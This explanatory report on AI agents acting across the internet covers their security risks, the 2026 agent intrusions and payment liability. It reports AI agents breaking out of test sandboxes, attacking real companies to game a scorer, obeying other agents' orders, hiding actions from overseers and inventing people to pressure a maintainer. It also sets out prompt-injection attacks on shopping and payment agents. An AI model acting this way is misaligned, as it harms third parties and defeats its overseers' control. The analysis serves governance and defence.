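# Rules for autonomous AI agents that act across the internet: security risks and proposals for international governance

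## What online AI agents are and how they act across borders

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a program that runs code or a payment service. Computer scientists have built software agents for decades, but for most of that time the agents worked only in narrow settings. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let agents work in more settings because they can take a loosely worded request, break it into parts and change the plan when something fails. By late 2026 consumers can subscribe to agents that read their email, log in to their accounts and fill in forms on websites in other countries, without anyone watching each step.

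Governments, companies and researchers disagree about what rules this calls for. Some think existing law, technical standards and better cyber defence are enough. Others want governments to register or license agents, require identification and records, restrict what agents can do, or sign binding treaties. Much of the disagreement is about who can see what an agent is doing, who can stop it, and which country that person is in.

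### Agents, chatbots and ordinary bots

*AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a white paper for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, defines agents as goal-directed software that plans, acts and corrects itself over several steps, using tools and with some autonomy. A basic chatbot answers one message and waits for the next. If it gives bad advice, a person still has to act on it, whereas an agent can take the action itself.

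Ordinary bots have also long acted online. Trading bots and ad-buying platforms, for example, place orders without a human click. But their makers set the objective and the permitted moves in advance, so, as Tang and Saadé point out, an observer could mostly list at design time what such a bot might do and how it might fail. Nobody can write that list for an agent, because the model chooses the intermediate steps while it runs.

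In practice, the boundary is blurred because companies also use "agent" for products in which ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and the model only fills in the content. A law that also covered these products would apply to much routine office automation, but limiting it to agents that choose their own steps would require a test to tell the two kinds apart.

Three roles recur. The developer is the company or group that trains the model on which an agent runs. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets what it may do. The user is the person on whose behalf it acts, and is often, though not always, the operator as well. (In law an "agent" is someone with authority to bind another person. The computing term carries no such meaning.)

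### One run, step by step

Suppose the owner of a repair shop in Brazil needs forty pump seals that are scarce there, and gives an agent the goal of getting them. The model first writes a plan to search for the part, compare sellers, check shipping and order. A language model produces only text, so the software around it has to turn that text into action. When the model writes a request to search the web for the part number, known as a tool call, the software runs the search and adds the resulting list of sellers to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another request, perhaps to open the page of a Japanese company that has the seals in stock. If that page limits each customer to two, the plan no longer works and the model writes a new one. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished, the software reaches a limit on time or cost, or a person steps in.

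Such a run can last a long time. Android Authority described ChatGPT Work, a product of the US developer OpenAI, as working on complex tasks for hours by breaking them into smaller steps, while the user can follow progress, change direction and approve certain actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe the company's later personal agents, called dots, as "always-on" agents that keep working between conversations. Each runs on its own cloud computer, so the work continues even if the shop owner closes her laptop.

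### How an agent gets into a service

Much of the web is open to any visitor, but mailboxes, shops and banks require a credential, such as a password, key or token, that gives access to whoever holds it. The crudest way to give an agent access is to let it use the user's own login. The user either shares the password or lets the agent work in a browser where they have already signed in. The agent's actions then appear to the service as the user's, and the agent can do anything the user can do there.

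A limited token gives the agent narrower access. Under OAuth, a widely used standard, the user signs in at the service and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues a token that the agent's software presents with each request. The token might allow reading a calendar but not sending mail. It can expire, and the user can cancel it without changing her password. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools and data, bases its authorisation on OAuth (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026, *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*).

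An agent may also have its own account, as a new employee would. This makes its actions easier to distinguish from a person's, if whoever opened the account said it was for an agent. On a site where anyone can sign up, an agent may be able to open the account itself.

All of these arrangements are forms of delegated authority, in which a user gives an agent permission to act for her, with a set scope and duration. Komaitis and Chowdhury argue that checking whether a user or device is genuine is no longer enough. A service also needs to know which agent is acting, for whom, with what permission and for how long, and whether anyone can withdraw that permission. Current products address part of this through settings. For apps that a user connects to ChatGPT, OpenAI lists options ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", with options in between for reading only and for low-risk actions.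 OpenAI says ChatGPT may also show a card before a supported action runs, where the user can refuse the action, allow it once or, in some cases, always allow it. Allowing more in advance lets the agent do more while the user is away, but gives her fewer chances to catch a mistake.

Permission settings also don't remove the model's vulnerability to prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which words the model should follow as instructions. A line hidden in a product review could tell the agent to forward the user's invoices to a stranger, and an agent with access to the user's mailbox might do it. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's red teams, the testers who attack a product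 before its release, had raised concerns about novel prompt injections against ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product. OpenAI had trained that agent to ask before making purchases and to refuse banking tasks.

### The scale in 2026

OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026 for adults on some of its more expensive plans. The launch excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Meta launched a rival, Muse, in the same month.

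The most quoted traffic figures cover all automated traffic, not only agents. They usually come from Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors and carries more than a fifth of the web. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published on 30 September, put automated traffic at more than half of what reaches the sites on its network and called agents the fastest-growing part. An earlier post on the company's blog, *Content Independence Day, one year on* by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, presented passing 50% as a milestone for agent traffic. However, that figure includes all non-human traffic, such as the crawlers that copy pages for search engines and for training models. In June, 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify were for AI training.

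Whether bots make up half of web traffic depends on what is counted. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported Cloudflare's figure for June, which was that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages, and The Stack gave 60.5% in August. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) put the share at only 35.49% for July to September, using Cloudflare's public data for requests of every kind. Much of the gap is probably because a person's browser fetches images and scripts along with each page, while many bots fetch only the page. Visits triggered by a user's request made up just 3.66% of AI crawling in the same quarter.

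*Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from DataDome, which sells bot detection. DataDome counted nearly 25 billion requests in the third quarter from what it labels AI agent traffic, but two Meta crawlers made half of them. Browsers controlled by agents made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August but still less than 1% of DataDome's monthly average for all AI traffic. Muse alone made 29.1 million requests between 22 September and 3 October, its first 12 days of full availability. What such agents do matters more than their number, and in a sample of Muse's traffic, 8.9% of requests went to logins, payment pages, shopping carts, forms and the like.

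These counts also miss an unknown number of agents. Detection systems catch traffic that is labeled as coming from an agent or matches a known pattern, but agents using an ordinary browser often pass for people, as Osmonbekov notes. The evidence suggests that agents are a small but very fast-growing share of web traffic, and that nobody has a reliable total.

### A case in four countries

In the repair shop example, a single run involves four countries. The owner, in Brazil, is both user and operator because she subscribes to the agent, sets the goal and chooses the permissions. A developer in the United States trained the model and provides the service. The agent runs on a machine that the developer rents in Ireland, and the company with the seals is in Japan. TechnologyChecker lists Ireland, along with Singapore and the Netherlands, among the data-centre hubs where bots make up the largest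 share of traffic.

Because of the limit of two per customer, the agent opens dozens of accounts, fills a basket in each to hold the stock, and reloads the order page thousands of times. The Japanese company's ordering system fails for six hours, and the company loses a day's sales. The case is invented, but an agent with a browser could carry out every step the agent takes in it.

| Party | What it can see | What it could do to stop the agent |
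|---|---|---|
| User in Brazil | Her instruction, the agent's progress reports and any approval cards; probably not each request to the shop | Cancel the task or withdraw the agent's permissions |
| Developer in the United States | Her account, the text going into and out of the model, and the tool calls; not the damage, unless someone reports it | Halt the run or suspend her account |
| Data-centre company in Ireland | Which customer rents the machine, and how much traffic it sends where; normally not the encrypted contents | Disconnect the machine |
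| Company in Japan | Requests from an Irish address, a burst of new accounts, and whatever the agent typed into its forms | Block the address or the accounts, though the agent may return from another address |

The company that suffers the harm knows least about who caused it. Muse is again an example. In DataDome's sample, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and similar infrastructure, so a website sees a data centre rather than a customer's home connection. Lee and Becker describe the same problem from Cloudflare's perspective in *Your site, your rules*. The agents that visit a site increasingly belong to someone other than the company that built them, and a site may trust a platform without trusting everyone who uses it. They propose that intermediaries pass along a line of data naming the operator behind each request. This would help the Japanese company only if the platforms filled it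 in honestly.

The time difference also makes it harder to respond. Tokyo is twelve hours ahead of São Paulo, so the one person who knows what the agent was for may be asleep when the ordering system fails. The Irish company could shut the agent down, but its customer is the American developer, and it cannot see what is happening at the shop in Japan. The developer is best placed to act because it can both see the run and end it. If the owner had instead used an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on a server she rented herself, its developer could not have seen or stopped the run. Who would have to pay for the lost sales is a separate legal question.

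### Where the harm comes from

The same six hours of failure could also have been caused by misuse, in which a person directs an agent to do harm and it complies. For example, the owner might have told the agent to get around the limit by any means, or to knock a rival's supplier offline.

Or she might have asked only for forty seals, while an outsider had planted text on a parts forum that made every agent reading it flood the Japanese site. This is hijacking by prompt injection, but someone with a stolen credential could also hijack an agent. The hijacker may be in a fifth country and have no connection with the user, the developer or the data centre.

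It is also possible that nobody intended the agent to open false accounts, and that it did so to get around a limit that was blocking its goal. Of these possibilities, harm that nobody asked for is the hardest to fit into older ideas about computer crime. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a real case of it, in which OpenAI agents autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

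Komaitis and Chowdhury resist calling agents "rogue" and locate the risk mainly in people who give capable systems consequential permissions. The pump seals case fits this view well, since an agent that could not open accounts would have got no further than two seals. The cause still matters, because different causes need different remedies. Finding and punishing the user deters misuse but does little about a hijacking in which she was the first victim. Better training by the developer may prevent unrequested steps, but it doesn't stop a criminal who runs his own model. The cases also look identical from Japan. Telling them apart would require a record of what the user asked and what the agent read, which the user in Brazil and the developer in the United States hold.

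Many of the proposed rules would license, log or limit agents. Licensing makes it unlawful to run or offer an agent without official permission. Logging means keeping a record of what an agent did, when, and under whose authority. Limiting means restricting what an agent can reach or do, or keeping a technical way to shut it down.

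## The cyber incidents and warnings behind the calls for rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without being told to. Other organisations soon disclosed similar but smaller incidents, and by December agencies in Britain and the United States were warning of deliberate attacks by people using agents. Supporters of new rules cite both the incidents and the warnings, although a rule that would have prevented the July break-in might do nothing to stop deliberate attacks.

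### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open access to the internet. To find the upper limit of its models' abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with attacks. The test was also very hard, and before July none of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

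Agents working mostly on these unsolved tasks left their test environment, contacted each other through an improvised message board and began looking for help on outside websites. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's request. According to a summary of the findings by Redwood's Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on the test, so most of them took no part, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

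The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had got by cheating, according to the METR and Redwood explanation that Forlini (2026) quotes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI (2026) had announced on 21 July that the agents went there for the test's solutions, but METR and Redwood found that they already had a trick for producing a correct answer to any task. Some of the agents had read online that the scorer checked the method as well as the answer. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

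Of the three sources of harm, this is clearly the one that nobody asked for. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but only inside the test. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking a real company fell outside the task. Some stopped, but most continued, in some cases reasoning that the other agents were doing it too, and none alerted OpenAI.

The agents did most of the damage between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July. Its staff traced the intrusion to their own test on 20 July, and the company named its models as the source on 21 July. It published a full technical report on 26 August, the same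 day METR and Redwood published theirs.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the public models and datasets on its site or the software it distributes, which could have harmed everyone who downloads them. The agents also used four accounts on four other services and got into an application run by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. OpenAI's agents also read 956 stored secrets on the company's own internal systems, though OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

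Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, reported the case to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. Its investigators tried to use commercial AI models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis it would normally expect to take days.

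OpenAI shut down the research model that had driven most of the intrusion and paused part of the training of models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models during training and testing. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An internal team had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI described the episode as a "warning shot". In response, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena and lawmakers proposed bills.

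The outside investigation covered only one week, which OpenAI had chosen, and the investigators had six days to do the work. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and these sometimes missed evidence or made mistakes, so the counts of 1,200 and 700 are approximate. Forlini also points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot fully judge how far the agents strayed from it. It is also unclear from this case how often an ordinary consumer agent would do the same. When OpenAI later ran the models with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some comparisons by a factor of more than 100.

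### Other test agents that reached real systems

OpenAI's announcement prompted its rival Anthropic to check its own records. Within ten days Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed break-ins at three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a case of its own on 4 August. On the same day OpenAI said that two outside testers, presumably including the institute, had seen its models go beyond the boundaries of a test. Meta made its own disclosure later that week.

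| Who ran the test | How the agents reached the internet | What they did there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They broke out of an isolated environment | Broke into Hugging Face and used accounts on other services |
| Anthropic, with the testing firm Irregular | A set-up error had left the connection open | Broke into three organisations |
| Meta, with Irregular | The same set-up error | Exploited a flaw at another company |
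| UK AI Security Institute | The institute allowed it on purpose | Targeted people and an open-source project; the institute found no resulting harm |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models behaved once there were signs that their targets were real. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised a real company and continued anyway, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the setting was fake, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The newest model stopped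 on its own when it realised that its target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That is fair for the newest model but less so for Opus 4.7, which had the relevant fact and attacked anyway. The company also sees a hopeful trend in the newest model's restraint, but admits that three isolated incidents can't establish one. Outsiders may find it more worrying that the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed nothing, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

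The British case involved more deception. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. However, an error in some of the prompts had led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within the rules. The institute can't say whether or when the agent's reasoning treated the people it contacted as real.

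Experts interpret these incidents differently. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions involved. She considers people who deliberately equip agents to do harm the more immediate danger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, answered that agents from several developers keep using methods nobody authorised, even though the developers have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to grouping the cases together. He thought their common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

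Mitchell is right about the setting. All of these agents had a hacking task and ran without the usual safeguards, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit...*, notes that the three companies' cases all came from internal tests rather than customers' use. But the setting can't be the whole explanation, because the British institute's agents overstepped even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. The incidents show that current agents can do serious unrequested harm, but not how often they would do it outside a test.

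### Attacks that people directed

Deliberate misuse has a longer public record. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in to make a handful of decisions in each operation. The model also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, calls the campaign the first publicly reported large-scale operation of its kind.

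A year later, attackers no longer needed state backing. On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate had risen more than sevenfold. People think AI played a part in many of these breaches, but the figure covers all reported breaches of this type and doesn't identify those that involved an agent.

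On 5 December the FBI issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). A presidential order directs US agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, so the term doesn't indicate how capable the tools are. The FBI warned that attackers had used agents since at least October against organisations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The agents handled several stages of an attack, from scouting a network to copying out its data. The FBI lists fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found credentials as typical signs of an agent.

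Much of the warning concerns ARTEX, an open-source program that tests a network's security by attacking it. Criminals were abusing it within weeks of its release in July, ThreatRoundup reported in *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). The program disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. A search of internet scans from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and legitimate security testers rather than attackers. Still, the spread after the takedown suggests that removing a tool from its main distribution site achieves little once people have copies.

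The FBI named no victims or culprits and gave no number of incidents. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the US cyber defence agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure operators, again without a figure. Nobody has published a reliable total for attacks by agents, or an estimate of how many would have happened anyway with older tools.

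The agencies also do not claim that agents have fundamentally changed attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre found that the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. ThreatRoundup gives a similar account of the American campaigns, in which people picked the targets and supervised the runs. So far, agents have mainly let criminals try familiar methods on more organisations at once.

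### A network test in December

It is less certain that this will last. On 1 December the British institute published the results of its hardest test yet, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to get all the way through an easier network. The institute's researchers then built a new series, including Zero Energy, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers left no deliberate way in, so an agent had to find weaknesses they did not know about.

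OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in every run they completed, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved at Hugging Face, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

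Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the agents more initial access than the designers intended. The lack of defenders probably mattered most. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Mythos Preview struggled against a hardened network with active defences in tests earlier in the year, and Hugging Face caught its intruders through its own monitoring. But a simulated network isn't always easier than a real one. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private data from Hugging Face in July, although the same model failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

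The result is strong evidence of what the best models can do to an unmonitored network, but only weak evidence of what a customer could do with the public version. It is more relevant to the near future, because someone who downloads an open-weight model of similar ability can remove its safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

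### Hijacking as an ingredient

Hijacking appears in two of the cases above, though none is mainly a hijacking case. During the British test, the agent planted hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI coding assistants to read them. This was prompt injection with an agent as the attacker, and no person had intended the incident.

At Hugging Face, agents accepted orders from one another. One agent noted in its reasoning that running unauthorised code on a real company's system would be wrong, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and proceeded. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not reliably distrust goals from other agents. A criminal could exploit the same weakness by posting such a message.

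Attackers can also use stolen credentials to take over agents. In January 2026 a badly configured database at Moltbook, a social network for agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens. Only 17,000 people were behind Moltbook's 1.5 million agents, and Csernatoni and Pawlak cite the exposure as an example of how an ordinary security lapse grows when software acts for people in bulk. They don't report that anyone used the tokens to take over an agent. Hijacking is therefore a well-established weakness, but it has not been the main cause of the major incidents of 2025 and 2026.

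### Why governments treat agents as a national-security matter

The US government was treating advanced models as a security issue before the Hugging Face intrusion. In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful systems before their release, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Around the same time, an export-control order barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, which in practice made the models unavailable to all customers for a time.

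One reason for the calls for rules is that AI agents could make cyberattacks cheaper. Breaking into a well-protected network used to take a skilled team, and the shortage of such people limited how many groups could do it. If a few hundred dollars of computing can replace some of that skill, small criminal groups can attempt attacks that once took an intelligence service. Developers can watch for such use on their own platforms, but Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (2026) notes that their best models are generally only a few months ahead of open-weight ones.

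Speed is another concern. The intruders at Hugging Face spread through several of its internal systems over a weekend, in thousands of small steps. A company can recover from that, but a hospital or an electricity supplier may have to stop its service while staff work out what has happened, harming the people who depend on it. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for far more widespread attacks. OpenAI, whose agents had just caused the summer's largest incident, helped to rally the signers.

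Agents also make cyberattacks harder to attribute. Investigators often recognise a state's hackers by their habits, such as the tools they prefer and the order in which they work. Colin Shea-Blymyer, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, told Defense One that these clues disappear if everyone uses agents that work the same way. He added that he was not sure much could be done about it.

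### When an accident looks like an attack

Without such clues, a government may mistake an accident originating in one country for an attack by another, a danger that did not exist when only people carried out intrusions of this size. If the agents that left OpenAI's test had instead got into the control systems of a foreign power grid, the operator would have seen a large, skilful intrusion with no obvious criminal purpose, which is how a state preparing for a conflict might behave. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue suspected an AI laboratory because of the agent's sophistication, but a defence ministry might well suspect a rival's military first.

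The trail could also have led investigators to someone uninvolved, because OpenAI's agents relayed part of their traffic through a stranger's account on another service. Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until five days after its announcement, and OpenAI itself did not know for most of that time. The delay was much longer for the organisations that Anthropic's models entered, because nobody was looking.

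An honest explanation might not settle things either. If a developer announces that its test caused an incident, it is saying what a government would want it to say to cover for a deliberate operation, and after the summer of 2026 that excuse is plausible. A real attack could therefore pass for an accident, just as an accident could be mistaken for an attack.

This danger remains hypothetical. The accidental intrusions of 2026 hit companies and software projects, and in each of the main cases the developer or tester came forward. Hugging Face also heard the explanation from an existing customer. A ministry in a rival state would have had much less reason to believe that explanation.

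## What can go wrong when agents use accounts and move money

An agent that can make payments can lose its user's money, and a mistaken payment is often harder to undo than an agent's other mistakes. How much the user could lose depends largely on whether the agent pays with the user's own bank login, a limited permission from a bank or card network, or a wallet or account of its own.

### Three ways for an agent to pay

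Giving an agent the customer's bank login takes the least preparation, but the bank then can't tell the agent from the customer. Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* reports that Americans are already giving agents their passwords. Such an agent faces only the limits that apply to the customer, such as a daily maximum for transfers, and with the full login it may be able to change even those.

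A limited permission lets the agent pay without the password. A card network can issue a substitute card number that works only at one shop or up to a set amount. In Britain, a customer can agree once to a limit, and approved software can then make bank payments within it. In *The three levels of agentic autonomy*, TrueLayer, which sells such payments, gives the example of an agent planning a wedding. The agent finds a band and asks to pay a £200 deposit. The user only has to tap "yes", because she has already authorised payments on that site up to a set amount.

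An agent can also spend from a separate account that its owner funds in advance, which limits losses to the balance. Some payment companies offer such accounts and check who owns them. The alternative is a crypto wallet, which anyone can create without giving a name. Anyone who has the wallet's secret key can spend the money in it.

| How the agent pays | Who sees the payment | Who can cap it | Who can reverse it | Who can identify the payer |
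|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's bank login | The bank, as if the customer had made it | The bank, through the customer's ordinary limits | The bank can ask for the money back, but an instant transfer is usually final | The bank knows the customer but not that an agent acted |
| Limited permission | The bank or card network, and the company holding the permission | The user chooses the cap and the bank or network enforces it | The card issuer, after a dispute; a bank transfer is as hard to recover as with a login | The bank or network knows the customer and usually the company holding the permission |
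| Account with a payment company | That company | The company and the account's owner | The company, if the money is still in its system | The company |
| Crypto wallet | Anyone can see the amount and the wallet addresses | The owner, through the balance or the wallet's software | Nobody, though the issuer of some tokens can freeze them | Often nobody, until the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers |

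### A hijacked payment

In a hypothetical case, a user in the United States with $4,000 in her bank account gives an agent her login and tells it to buy a used camera for up to $300. The agent opens a listing in which a criminal has hidden a prompt injection. According to the hidden text, the seller accepts only bank transfers, and the total is $2,900 because it includes a refundable customs deposit. The agent adds the criminal's account as a new payee and sends $2,900. The login is genuine and the account holds enough money, so the bank may see nothing wrong.

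A spending cap of $300 would have stopped this payment if the bank had enforced it. The user did set a limit in her request, but only the model was applying it, and the criminal had deceived the model. The cap also has to cover total spending, because if it applies to each payment separately, the agent can lose the same $2,900 in ten payments of $290. Even then, one payment of $290 would go through.

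A list of approved payees would have stopped a payment of any size to the criminal's account, provided the agent could not edit the list. Such a list works better for a business that pays the same suppliers every month than for someone shopping for a camera. If the user approves a whole marketplace, the criminal can open a shop there. The list also would not stop an agent from paying an approved supplier ten times the amount due.

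Asking the user to confirm the payment might have helped, depending on who wrote the request. The user would probably have refused if the bank's own app had shown $2,900 and an unfamiliar name, but a request written by the agent might have asked only whether to pay for the camera. EU rules and the British rules based on them generally require customers to confirm an online payment with a code that works only for that amount and payee. But an agent that can read the user's text messages may be able to enter the code itself. People also stop reading confirmations when they get too many.

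With both a total cap and a payee list, the user could lose at most $300, and only to someone they had already approved. The law firm Ashfords, in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), suggests further limits on how often an agent may pay, for how long and in which countries, and a reliable way to pause it. It argues that a clause in the terms of service isn't enough, because these limits define what the user has actually consented to.

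### Who bears the loss

In the United States, how much the user loses depends on whether the law treats the transfer as unauthorised. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a customer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer loses at most $50. But under Regulation E, which implements the Act, a customer who gives someone else access to her account is responsible for the transfers that person makes, even ones she didn't ask for, until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. If this rule also applies when she gives access to software, the user in the example loses all $2,900.

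She could reply that Regulation E also protects customers when a criminal obtains their means of access by fraud. The bank could answer that this criminal never had her login and only influenced the agent that did. The rules predate agents and do not settle the point. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, accepts that agent payments may open new gaps in the Act. In June Congressman Bill Foster also doubted that the law was clear enough about agent payments that go wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

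A credit card would have given her another way to seek a refund. The $50 limit again covers only unauthorised use, but a cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrive, no matter who placed the order. In April 2026, American Express went further and promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. Payments Dive reports that the customer must have authorised the agent, and the agent must have sent the company a verified record of what the customer intended to buy.

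Britain is more generous to victims of scams. A bank must refund all but the first £35 of an unauthorised payment unless the customer was grossly negligent, though it might argue that giving a password to an agent is gross negligence. Since October 2024 banks have also had to reimburse most people who were tricked into making a transfer themselves. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, explains that the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000. If the example were in pounds, the user would get back at least £2,800 of her £2,900, because her bank may deduct up to £100, and each firm would pay about half. But regulators wrote this rule for people who are deceived, and it is unclear whether it covers someone whose software was deceived.

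EU law also distinguishes authorised from unauthorised payments, but it has no general refund for scams like Britain's.

| Payment | User's loss if the law treats it as unauthorised | User's loss if the law treats it as authorised |
|---|---|---|
| US bank transfer of $2,900 | Up to $50 | $2,900 |
| US credit card payment of $2,900 | Up to $50 | $2,900, unless she wins a dispute over the missing camera |
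| UK bank transfer of £2,900 | Up to £35 | Up to £100 if the scam rule applies, otherwise £2,900 |
| EU bank transfer of €2,900 | Up to €50 | €2,900 |

The table assumes that the user reports the loss promptly and was not grossly negligent. Her loss therefore depends mainly on whether the payment counts as authorised, a distinction that fits agents badly. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, points out that someone who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month has not specifically authorised any single payment. Ashurst adds that neither EU nor UK payment law provides for AI acting on a payer's behalf. In July 2026 the UK Treasury asked whether its rules on authentication, consent and liability still work for payments made by agents, according to Lewis Silkin (2026).

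As Ashfords argues, few people would trust agents if users bore the loss from every payment an agent was technically permitted to make, but providers might find agents too expensive to offer if they had to cover every unexpected result. Merchants disagree about who should be liable. Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks* describes a survey about a disputed £2,000 purchase by an agent. Of those who answered, 24% said liability would depend on the circumstances, 21% wanted to share it and 18% would hold the AI vendor responsible.

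According to an analysis by the firm Gamma Law, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), software has no legal personality in the United States. An agent therefore cannot be made to pay for the losses it causes, and courts have to find a user, developer, platform or other party to hold responsible.

### What agents have lost so far

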